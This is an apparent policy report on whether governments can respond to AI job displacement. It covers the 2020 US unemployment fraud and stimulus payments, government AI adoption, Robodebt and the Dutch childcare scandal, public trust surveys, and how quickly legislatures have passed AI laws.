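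States also paid many people who did not qualify. In four states (California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan), the inspector general estimated that 42.4 per cent of the money paid under two of the programmes in the first six months was improper, including 13.8 per cent that probably went to fraudsters. The estimates come from a sample of 214 claims, and the auditors chose the states partly because they looked risky, so the rates don't apply to the whole country. An improper payment can go to someone who deserved it but lacked the paperwork. In Michigan the improper rate was 67.9 per cent and the fraud rate only 3.9 per cent, largely because the state's form left out questions about whether the applicant was able and available to work.

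GAO's second *Unemployment Insurance* report estimates that fraud nationwide took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of all benefits paid during the pandemic. The Labor Department said GAO's method "likely overestimates" fraud (Government Executive, *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says*, 2023), but did not deny that fraud was rampant early on. By May 2023 states had recovered $1.2 billion, about 1 per cent of the estimated fraud.

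Most of the weakness was in the new programme for the self-employed. For its first nine months, applicants only had to declare that they had lost work. In the inspector general's sample, 22 of the programme's 98 claims were probably fraudulent, compared with 3 of 116 ordinary claims. One fraudulent claim came from the same three-bedroom house as 90 others. A computer could easily have spotted this, but in March 2020 only a handful of state agencies were using the shared database to compare their claims with other states'. Federal warnings also came late. The Labor Department told California in July that it was missing a check on earnings, and by the end of August the state had paid out about $25.4 billion under the programme, including the weekly supplement.

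It would be unfair to call all this incompetence. States began paying the self-employed after an average of 38 days, although the Labor Department says that even a swift launch of a new benefit normally takes 30 to 48 months. GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2022) describes states trying to pay quickly and limit errors at the same time. They lacked the records and trained staff to do both. GAO also reviewed 30 studies of expanded benefits in this and the previous recession and concluded that the benefits helped stabilise the economy and had only a limited effect on people's willingness to return to work.

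States could handle a gradual loss of jobs to AI much more easily than a sudden wave of layoffs across many companies, which would be more like the surge in unemployment claims in 2020. If AI displaced 1 per cent of US workers a year, states would receive about 31,000 more claims a week, on top of the usual 220,000 or so. At 5 per cent a year, they would receive about 154,000 more a week, an increase of 70 per cent. They could probably cope with the first increase, and with the second if they had a year or two to hire.

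### Why the stimulus checks arrived sooner

The law of March 2020 also gave most adults $1,200, plus $500 for each child. The IRS began paying 15 days after the law passed, compared with about ten weeks for a similar payment in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). By June 5 it had sent nearly 159 million payments worth about $267 billion, three-quarters of them straight into bank accounts. The Census Bureau's *Joint Federal Research Found That More Than 90% of Potentially Eligible Individuals* (2023) reports that 92 per cent of eligible people had received the money by the end of the year.

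| | Stimulus payments | Unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | One federal agency | 53 state and territorial agencies |
| What officials had to know | Income and family on a recent tax return | Past earnings, why the job ended, and availability for work each week |
| Speed | 55% of recipients paid in the first week, 95% within six weeks | 70% of first payments within 21 days, in six states |
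| Errors | $1.4 billion to dead people by the end of April 2020 | $100–135 billion in fraud over the pandemic |
| People kept out of poverty in 2020 | 11.7 million | 5.5 million |

The figures within each of the rows on speed and errors aren't quite comparable. The six weeks run from the start of the programme, while the 21 days relate to each person's claim. The payments to dead people, which Good Morning America reported, came to just half a per cent of the money sent by early June, but they were only one kind of mistake.

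The poverty figures come from the Census Bureau's *Two Rounds of Stimulus Payments Lifted 11.7 Million People Out of Poverty* (2021) and Fox (2021), in *Supplemental Poverty Measure*. They cover two rounds of stimulus payments and assume that people would have behaved the same way without the money. Statisticians later found errors in the poverty thresholds they used, but *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) concludes that correcting these errors makes no meaningful difference to the published poverty rates. The supplemental poverty rate fell to 9.1 per cent in 2020, the lowest since the series began in 2009, despite mass unemployment.

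The IRS was faster mainly because it had less to find out. It already knew most people's income and family size, and in many cases their bank details. Unemployment offices had to confirm job losses for millions of people at once, contact employers and check again the following week, through dozens of separate systems. Better computers made a modest difference. States with modern systems launched the extended benefits 15 days earlier on average than the others, and the programme for the self-employed 8 days earlier.

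The stimulus payments had their own weaknesses. About 12 million people earned too little to file a tax return, and many of them had to register to get paid. Holtzblatt, in *The IRS Delivered Economic Impact Payments In Record Time*, reports that about four in ten adults in poverty had not received the money by mid-to-late May. Old tax returns were also a poor guide to who needed help. A single person who earned $100,000 in 2019 and lost her job in April 2020 got no payment that spring, while a colleague on $60,000 who kept his job got the full $1,200.

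The same trade-off between speed and targeting applies to help for people displaced by AI. A basic income would be quick to pay and fairly secure against fraud, while insurance linked to past earnings would need up-to-date records. In 2020 Congress settled on a flat $600 supplement partly because many state systems could not calculate a percentage of each worker's old wage. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned. A negative income tax would also need current information, because last year's tax return won't show that someone lost her job last month.

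Before a crisis, governments could build a register that links monthly earnings to a verified identity and a bank account, which would make almost any of these schemes faster. According to McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, India's digital identity and payment systems already reach its whole population, and Estonia and Denmark rank among the leading digital governments. McBride works for the Tony Blair Institute, which promotes technology in government, but these examples at least show that a country doesn't need its own leading AI companies to build such a system.

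### Can AI make governments more capable?

Much government work consists of reading documents, checking them against rules and answering questions, which AI can increasingly do. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, argues that the US government is adopting AI too slowly. Vaintrob blames a shortage of technical staff, old computer systems, complicated purchasing rules, and incentives that punish officials for failed experiments but barely reward them for successful ones.

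Vaintrob expects the gap with the private sector to widen, because organisations that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use the next version. A constant delay also matters more as progress continues. If AI's capabilities double every year, an agency two years behind always has a quarter of the leaders' capabilities, but the absolute gap doubles each year. A government in this position might be unable to supervise AI companies or respond to a crisis. It might then adopt AI in a hurry, with little testing and little bargaining power over suppliers.

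AI systems could make dangerous mistakes, and the people who control them could gain hidden influence over the state. Vaintrob therefore prefers measures that make government adoption of AI both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff and cleaning up government data. She also wants contingency plans in case the government fails to keep up.

Adoption has accelerated since she wrote. Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, according to Brookings, 69 per cent more than in 2024 and about five times the number in 2023. But nearly 60 per cent of those with a known status were pilots or at an earlier stage, and five large agencies accounted for over half the total. Agencies compile these lists themselves, under reporting rules that have changed, and the count doesn't measure whether anyone gets a benefit sooner.

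Trials in Britain measured the effects more directly. In one that the government published in June 2025, 20,000 officials used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In an evaluation released in early 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits, compared users with non-users and estimated the saving at 19 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade found that Copilot saved time on writing but found no evidence that its staff became more productive overall.

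These savings amount to about 4 to 6 per cent of a working day, which is useful but would have done little to help Florida handle 26 times its usual number of claims. However, the trials began in late 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then. The trials also gave people an assistant without otherwise changing their jobs. Xavier argues that public bodies benefit from AI only when they also change their routines, data and lines of responsibility. The tax department that ignored its own fraud model is an example. The largest gains would probably come from redesigning the whole claims process so that AI handled simple cases and trained staff had time for difficult ones.

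Cutting staff first can make such a redesign harder. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) promised to modernise federal technology. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argues that DOGE did little about the known obstacles to AI adoption and may have made some of them worse. Officials who associate AI with layoffs also have a reason not to help introduce it.

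### When automated decisions go wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how a simple program can harm hundreds of thousands of people. To find benefit recipients who had under-reported their earnings, it spread their yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The program calculated that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight and sent her a bill for benefits she was entitled to. She had to find old payslips to prove the bill wrong.

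The government had no legal basis for raising debts this way. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts, and a royal commission in 2023 condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal. Staff and lawyers had raised concerns for years, so the main failure was that ministers and senior officials continued the scheme anyway.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Officials used a risk-scoring model to help choose whom to investigate, and the model counted foreign nationality as a warning sign. They then applied the law so harshly that a small mistake could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit. Some parents lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

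Neither scheme used anything like today's AI, and a modern system would probably interpret a student's irregular earnings correctly. But a more accurate system can still flag more innocent people than fraudsters, because honest claimants vastly outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose 3 per cent of a million claims are fraudulent, and a system catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 27,000 fraudulent claims and 48,500 honest ones. If the agency stops payments automatically, nearly two-thirds of the people it punishes have done nothing wrong. Trained staff could instead check the flagged claims first, without having to look at the more than 900,000 others.

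In 2020, American states paid first and checked too little. The Australian and Dutch authorities made the opposite mistake and presumed people guilty unless they could prove their innocence. A government that has just lost billions to fraud will be tempted to switch to the second approach, which could destroy the trust it needs. An agency would avoid the worst of both mistakes if it verified identities at the start, paid before doing further checks, and let people appeal before it took any money back.

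US agencies have to document the testing, monitoring and appeals for AI uses that form the main basis of an important decision. Brookings found that in 2025 more than 85 per cent of such systems already in use lacked some of this information. Outsiders can't tell whether the undocumented safeguards exist.

### A state too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues extend these worries to AI that matches or exceeds the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They borrow Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which liberty survives only while the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Technology can push a country out of the corridor by making the state too strong or too weak relative to society.

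One risk is the "despotic Leviathan", a state with too much power over its citizens. Governments can regulate only what they can observe, and for most of history they could observe little. Even a police state needed people to read letters and follow suspects. AI could analyse payments, messages and movements as they happen, and carry out orders that a human official might refuse. The earnings register that would let a government pay displaced workers within days could also help it choose which critics to cut off from support.

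The "absent Leviathan" is a state that can no longer govern. Companies and other groups might use thousands of AI agents to organise themselves, settle disputes and provide services better than public agencies do. They could also find loopholes faster than officials could close them. People would then have less reason to obey the state or pay for it. Vaintrob similarly fears a government that falls too far behind. Such a state could not tax AI's profits, however many people voted for the tax.

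Bullock and colleagues recommend meaningful human oversight, technical protections for privacy, and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions. Their argument is mostly theoretical, and they give no way of measuring how close a country is to having a despotic state or an absent one. It is most convincing as a warning that "more capacity" is too vague a goal. A government could become despotic towards some people and absent for others if, for example, it used software to examine every benefit claimant each week but had too few auditors to check an AI company's accounts.

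## How does public trust change what a government can do?

Public trust affects how much a government can achieve with the money, staff and laws it already has. People who expect fair treatment are more likely to pay what they owe, share personal information and wait for a promised benefit. If people expect officials to cheat them, the officials have to chase them for payments and information. Many studies find this pattern, but few can show that trust causes the cooperation. Trust can also do harm when a government doesn't deserve it.

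### Trust in governments to handle AI

Americans trust their government to regulate AI less than people in any of the other 29 countries in a survey by the polling company Ipsos. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, puts the US figure at 31 per cent, compared with 81 per cent in Singapore and an average of 54 per cent. Japan, Hungary and Britain are also below 40 per cent.

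More recent US surveys find that people have similar doubts but also want more regulation. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 67 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 per cent of Republicans. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) instead covers how people feel about governments' own use of AI.

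| Survey | Dates and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, reported by Stanford HAI | March–April 2025; 23,216 adults in 30 countries | Whether people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly | 54% do on average |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026; 5,119 US adults | How much confidence people have in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% have not too much or none |
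| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026; 1,330 adult US citizens | Whether the government has done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
| OECD | Mostly September–November 2025; adults in 33 member countries | How confident people are that government use of AI will achieve each of six outcomes | 35% confident of none, 22% of five or six |

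The wording of a question affects how much trust a survey finds. Another Pew survey, also from spring 2025, found that 44 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent did not. That is 13 percentage points more trust than Ipsos found at about the same time. Ipsos also conducts its surveys online, so its samples in several poorer countries are more urban and educated than the general population.

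In the OECD survey, 43 per cent of people were confident that AI would help agencies tailor services to individual needs, but only 35 per cent expected it to treat people fairly and 32 per cent expected it to keep their personal information safe. Individuals who trust their government tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but countries with high trust aren't consistently more hopeful than others. In Norway, where most people trust the national government, over 40 per cent weren't confident of any of the six outcomes in the survey. The same was true in Estonia, despite its excellent digital services. Many of these opinions may be weakly held, since up to a quarter of people gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know.

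### Following rules and paying tax

The Covid-19 pandemic tested whether people would follow demanding instructions that officials could rarely enforce. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study of 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusted infection rates for factors such as season and altitude, then compared them with 28 measures of health care, government and society. Infection rates were lower where more people trusted the government, and the link was stronger for trust in other people. If trust was the cause, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13 per cent of infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40 per cent. Neither official scores for pandemic preparedness nor a standard measure of government effectiveness was linked to infection rates.

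The study compares whole countries and was not designed to show cause. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less corruption and less inequality, either of which might have helped. Trust was not linked to the proportion of infected people who died. One would expect this if trust works by changing behaviour, because caution does more to prevent infection than to help people survive it. Among richer countries, vaccination rates were also higher where trust was higher.

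Studies of individuals show similar but modest links. Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, in *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic*, combined 67 studies and found small to moderate correlations between political trust and outcomes such as compliance and vaccination. Correlations of around 0.1 are common in research on political trust, and a correlation of that size means trust accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences between people in the outcome.

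Levi's claim that trust leads people to pay taxes they could have dodged is harder to test, because people hide evasion, but Britain's poll tax provides some evidence. In 1990 the government replaced a local property tax with a flat charge per adult, which many people thought grossly unfair. Non-payment soared, and the economists Timothy Besley, Anders Jensen and Torsten Persson found that it stayed above its old level for years after the government dropped the tax in 1993. This is fairly good evidence that an unfair tax can reduce compliance long after it ends, although some people may simply have learned that they could get away with not paying.

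Trust probably matters most for taxing income that only the earner reports, such as a sole trader's profits, so it would matter more if AI led many people to work for themselves.

A government also needs voters' support to introduce a tax. People who trust government are slightly more likely to favour public spending, but this may be because left-leaning people are more likely to do both. In three survey experiments, the political scientist Kyle Peyton used information about corruption to change how much Americans trusted their government. Their trust changed considerably, but their support for redistribution barely changed. A government that wants a new tax on AI profits therefore can't count on greater trust to win voters' support.

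### Waiting, sharing data and signing up

Some policies cost money now and pay out years later. Suppose a government asks each household for $500 a year to build up a wealth fund, and promises to pay back $1,000 a year for the same number of years afterwards. Leaving interest aside, a household that thinks the government is 90 per cent likely to pay expects an average of $900 for every $500 it puts in. A household that thinks the chance is 30 per cent expects only $300 and would sensibly refuse, even if it agreed with every forecast about AI.

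Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews found in survey experiments that Americans give less weight to distant benefits largely because they doubt the benefits will arrive. Most other evidence on this point is correlational. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) concludes that long time horizons and uncertainty leave policies open to scepticism. Environmental policies often impose costs before they bring benefits, and *How is political trust associated with economic and environmental policy prioritization?* describes research in which people with little trust in government support them less. Some suspect that special interests are behind the policies, or that the government wants more control over citizens.

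Distrust also makes people reluctant to share data. In a 2024 OECD survey, 37 per cent of people said they did not trust their government with data it collected through digital tools and AI, while 32 per cent said they did. When the health service in England planned in 2021 to pool patients' records from family doctors, more than a million people opted out in about a month, and the government postponed the scheme indefinitely. It had given patients little notice, so some may have objected to the haste more than to the idea. A register of earnings and bank accounts, which would speed up payments to displaced workers, could meet similar resistance.

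The best causal evidence concerns whether people take up public services, because researchers can study events that suddenly gave people a reason for suspicion. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann compared children born before and after the news in different districts and found that vaccination fell most where Islamist parties had the most support.

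Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang found that Hispanic citizens in the United States became less likely to claim food stamps or sign up for subsidised health insurance as local police, county by county, began sharing fingerprints with immigration authorities. These citizens were entitled to both benefits and could not be deported, but many may have feared for relatives. If a government let immigration officers or the police search its register of displaced workers, some of those workers would probably avoid registering.

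### Why distrustful people want more regulation

In separate surveys, 67 per cent of Americans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI and 65 per cent thought it had done too little, so roughly 32 per cent or more must hold both views. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 adults, 80 per cent supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk.

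*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) explains why people might want more from a government they distrust. It uses surveys from up to 57 countries, and its main measure is whether people think most others can be trusted. Differences in distrust account for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps needed to open a business. After allowing for income, education and population, the paper's estimates imply that a country where 70 per cent of people distrust others requires about 77 per cent more steps than one where 30 per cent do.

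The explanation is that people fear each other more than they fear bad officials. Suppose a new business produces $10,000 of value, but a careless owner also does $30,000 of damage to the neighbours. If one owner in ten is careless, the average business brings a net gain of $7,000, and voters have no reason to restrict entry. If half are careless, the average business causes a net loss of $5,000. Corrupt officials who sold permits to only half the applicants, without checking who was careless, would still cut the loss to $2,500 per applicant, so voters would be right to prefer bad regulation to none.

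In the full model, families also decide whether to raise their children to behave well towards strangers. Raising honest children is worthwhile if families expect honesty and light regulation, but not if they expect bribery and heavy regulation. Both situations sustain themselves, so a country can be stuck with distrust, corruption and heavy regulation.

Aghion and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with distrust causing demand for regulation but does not prove it. The correlation disappears among poor countries. They attribute this partly to former socialist countries, where governments gave up control of the economy while people still distrusted each other. There, as the paper's model predicts, corruption rose and people wanted more government control.

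The theory fits AI fairly well if voters see AI companies as the careless owners. In the Verasight poll, 43 per cent said that the rules AI companies propose are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent said mainly to protect the public. When the government and a company disagree over safety, 49 per cent would give the government the final say and 16 per cent the company. However, in Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), a survey of 2,036 Americans, 50 per cent trusted technology companies to govern AI well, only 35 per cent trusted the federal government, and 56 per cent trusted independent experts. People may think that companies understand AI better than the government does and still not want them to judge their own products.

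Distrust could therefore push legislators towards bans and disclosure rules and away from insurance and wealth funds. Bans and disclosure rules cost voters little directly, so voters can support them without expecting much from the government. Insurance and wealth funds need money before they can pay out benefits. In Fathom's survey, 72 per cent supported economic help for people who lose their jobs to AI, but the question didn't include a price.

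### Poor services and low trust

Bad service can lower trust, and low trust can then deprive an agency of the money or cooperation it needs to improve. *Distrustful Complacency and the COVID‐19 Vaccine* cites a history of smallpox outbreaks in which poor handling by the authorities increased distrust. People then refused to comply and rioted, and the outbreaks got worse.

The US tax agency went through a similar decline more slowly. Congress cut its budget repeatedly after 2010, and the agency lost more support in 2013 when it admitted giving extra scrutiny to conservative groups. In 2015 it answered only 38 per cent of calls from people who wanted to speak to someone. Congress provided new money in 2022, and the agency hired more staff. By its own measure, it answered 87 per cent of calls in the 2023 filing season. Congress has since taken back much of the money, so better service did not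 secure lasting political support.

The danger of this loop depends on how strongly trust and service quality affect each other. Suppose a 10-point fall in trust lowers service quality by 5 points, and a 10-point fall in quality lowers trust by 5. A scandal that initially lowers trust by 10 points then ends up lowering it by about 13, because each further drop in trust is a quarter the size of the one before. If both effects were 9 points instead of 5, the same scandal would eventually lower trust by about 53 points.

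For national governments, the weaker version of the feedback loop between trust and performance seems closer to the truth. The OECD finds that people who are satisfied with administrative services are 5.4 percentage points more likely to trust the civil service, but the link with trust in the national government is smaller. Trust has also recovered more easily than it would have in a runaway loop. In countries that took part in all three OECD surveys, the share of people who trust the national government fell from 43.2 per cent in 2021 to 40.8 per cent in 2023, then rose to 42.7 per cent in 2025.

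Trust in national governments depends more on how people think ministers make big decisions, such as whether they use good evidence and balance the interests of different generations, than on how well everyday services run. If a government paid every displaced worker on time, after the delays and fraud of 2020, people might think better of its benefits offices without trusting the government much more.

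### When more trust is worse

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks increasing trust is the wrong aim. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and later talks, she distinguishes trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which institutions have or lack. She argues that people should try to trust institutions that are competent, honest and reliable, and to distrust those that aren't. To do this, they need evidence they can check, which publishing huge amounts of information doesn't necessarily provide. For example, a benefits agency could publish its entire AI system online without helping a claimant understand why it had turned her down.

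Misplaced trust can harm people. Australians who believed the Robodebt letters paid money they didn't owe. Devine and colleagues report that during the pandemic, Americans who trusted President Trump complied less with health measures and were more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Trust can also make people complacent. *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19* suggests that some people relied too much on the government and made less effort themselves.

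High reported trust is especially hard to interpret where governments restrict dissent, because people may be afraid to say what they think. Researchers can partly get around this with a list experiment. Each person in one group reads three harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. A second group does the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the ruling party". If people in the first group agree with 1.8 statements on average and those in the second with 2.4, the difference implies that about 60 per cent support the party, but nobody has revealed their own view.

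Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments to measure support for the Communist Party in China. More than 90 per cent of people expressed support when asked directly, but the list experiments put support at between 50 and 70 per cent. In Russia in 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues found that most of President Putin's reported support was genuine. Fear therefore distorts answers more in some places than in others.

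Singapore ranks highest, at 81 per cent, in Stanford HAI's comparison of trust in AI regulation, which does not include China. Singapore's government runs very good public services but also restricts protest and the press, so the figure could reflect good government, people's caution about criticising it, or both. The ranking is therefore not proof that the government's approach to AI has persuaded the public.

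American answers depend heavily on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports these shares of people with little or no confidence:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the government to regulate AI: Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| In the government to regulate AI: Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| In US companies to develop and use AI responsibly: Democrats | 59% | 65% |
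| In US companies to develop and use AI responsibly: Republicans | 60% | 53% |

A Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the two surveys. The government's technical ability to regulate AI can't have worsened for Democrats while improving for Republicans, so much of the change must reflect party loyalty or different views of what good regulation is. The five-point rise in the national average hides most of this movement. These partisan shifts mean that a programme for displaced workers could lose the confidence of millions of people after an election, even if the same staff ran it the same way.

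### What has raised trust

The strongest evidence that governments can earn trust comes from Sierra Leone. About two years before Ebola arrived there in 2014, researchers randomly chose some government clinics to receive either monitoring by local residents or awards for good staff. Patients used these clinics more and were more satisfied with them. When the epidemic came, the surrounding areas reported more cases but had fewer deaths, probably because more people with symptoms were willing to seek care. Because the clinics were chosen at random, this is good evidence that the programs caused these changes, though the clinics started from a very low level.

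In Liberia, the government sent local people from door to door during the Ebola epidemic to explain its health rules. Lily Tsai, Benjamin Morse and Robert Blair found that this increased compliance, support for unpopular measures and trust in the government. Residents found the messengers credible partly because they knew where to find anyone who lied. Unions or local job centres might be able to explain government policies in the same way to people who lose their jobs to AI.

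Honesty about bad news also helps build trust, but it can reduce support for a policy. In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found that being open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. A minister who admits that some jobs won't come back may therefore lose support at first but be more believable later.

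Giving people more influence may raise trust, but the evidence is weaker. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) finds that only 31 per cent of people feel they have a say in what the government does. These people are much more likely than others to trust the government, but after accounting for other differences between people, the gap in trust in the national government is only about three percentage points. Trust may also make people feel that they have a say.

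Citizens' assemblies are one way to give people that influence. Organisers choose members by lottery, usually adjusting the selection to reflect the population, and the members hear from experts before voting on recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and a year later 66 per cent of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. The assembly helped politicians act on an issue they had avoided for decades, but it's less clear that it made the wider public trust them more. In 2024, Belgium convened 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss the future of AI in the European Union. Their report offers useful advice, but it doesn't show that the process increased trust.

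Taiwan has gone further in linking consultation to law. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people, inviting them to discuss online fraud, including scam advertisements made with AI. About 450 of those who volunteered debated the problem in small online discussions that software helped to run and summarise. They strongly supported making platforms verify who was paying for advertisements, and in July parliament passed a law requiring this. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the consultation, has since claimed that scam advertisements fell by more than 90 per cent.

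This is impressive policymaking, but it doesn't measure trust. Tang often points out that approval of Taiwan's president rose from about 9 per cent in 2014 to over 70 per cent in 2020, while the government was holding many such consultations. But by 2020 Taiwan had also elected a different president and handled the first months of Covid-19 unusually well, so the consultations may explain only a small part of the rise.

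Consultation can also backfire if politicians ignore the results. President Macron promised in 2019 that the proposals of a French citizens' convention on climate change would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. His government then rejected or weakened many of them. When the convention's 150 members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had used their work. Across the OECD, only 32 per cent of people expect their government to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

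## Can legislatures act in time and on what most voters want?

Whether a legislature acts in time is a separate question from whether it does what most voters want. Several legislatures have passed AI safety laws, usually after a few months to three years of work, but they have done very little to share AI's gains. Whether they follow the majority is harder to measure. Research on the United States suggests that richer people have more influence than the middle class, though the gap is probably smaller than headlines about "oligarchy" implied.

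### Why laws take so long

The political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone who can block a new law a "veto player". Laws are harder to change when there are more veto players and when their views are further apart.

Suppose AI rules range from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict), and current law is at 2. Each veto player accepts any change that brings the law closer to what it wants. A House that wants 6 accepts anything from 2 to 10, and a Senate that wants 5 accepts anything up to 8. A president who wants 3 accepts anything up to 4, so the three can't agree on a law stricter than 4. If the president instead wants 2, they can't agree on any change.

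AI progress can loosen the law without a vote, because old rules cover less of what new systems do. If the law's effective strictness falls from 2 to 0, a president who wants 3 will accept anything up to 6, instead of 4. Deadlock therefore tends to ease once a problem gets bad enough, which may be too late for the people it has already harmed.

Voting rules would make a tax on AI profits easier to pass than an AI safety law in the United States, but harder in the European Union. Most US bills need a majority in the House, 60 of 100 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Tax and spending bills can instead pass the Senate with a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation. In the EU, a large majority of member states can pass AI rules together with the European Parliament, but tax laws generally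 need all 27 governments to agree.

### How fast legislatures have moved

| Place | Main measure | Time from draft to approval | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | 37 months, from April 2021 to May 2024 | In stages from February 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | About 7 months in the parliament elected in 2024 | January 2026 |
| California | SB 53, on the most advanced models | About 9 months, to September 2025 | January 2026 |
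| China | Interim rules on generative AI | 3 months, to July 2023 | August 2023 |
| United Kingdom | None on the most advanced models | Promised in 2024 | – |
| US Congress | None on developing advanced models | Several bills proposed | – |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models while still negotiating the rest. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. But technical standards were late, some countries had not appointed regulators, and businesses complained about the cost. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify digital rules. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to move the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

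Job applicants will therefore get these protections more than six and a half years after they were first proposed. Governments still had work to do after the Act passed, and few thought they could meet the approaching deadline, so the EU agreed on the delay in about six months.

South Korea's parliament merged 19 AI bills into one law in December 2024, during a crisis over the president's attempt to impose martial law. An earlier parliament had let similar bills lapse. The law is mild, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least a year.

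Few institutions in Britain can block a government's legislation, but this hasn't led to quick action on AI. The Labour Party won a large majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for companies developing the most powerful AI models. Nearly two years later, it had not introduced a bill. Ministers worried about driving away investment and wanted to stay close to the United States.

China moved fastest because government agencies wrote the rules themselves. They published a draft in April 2023 and softened it after hearing from companies and experts. Chinese voters can't remove the people who made that compromise, so the speed is weak evidence that the rules serve most citizens.

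US states have been much faster than Congress. In 2025, 38 of them adopted about 100 AI measures, many of them narrow. California's governor vetoed a bill on advanced models in 2024, then signed a less strict one, SB 53, a year later. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced models. State laws can also be delayed. Colorado passed a broad law against AI discrimination in 2024 and postponed it before it took effect.

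### Congress and the fight over state laws

Congress has passed some narrow AI laws. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, which took 11 months to pass, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Later that year, Congress set rules for how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US tech policy roundup*. The first law had clear victims to protect, and the later rules were part of a defence bill that Congress passes every year.

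Broader bills have repeatedly run into a dispute over preemption, where a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) recounts that the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to remove a provision blocking most state AI laws from a budget bill, and that a second attempt failed when Republican leaders left it out of the defence bill. In March 2026 President Trump asked Congress again to override state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described passage as unlikely, partly because the Iran war, government funding and the coming elections left Congress little time.

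A bipartisan group in the House then offered a compromise, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Roll Call describes in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but not laws about how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

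Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that a company trains one model for the whole country, so conflicting state rules on development could be expensive, and California's legislature could in effect set the rules for Texans. The argument against preemption is that Congress has a poor record of replacing the state rules it removes. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the draft a "generational mistake" because states could no longer go further than the federal rules.

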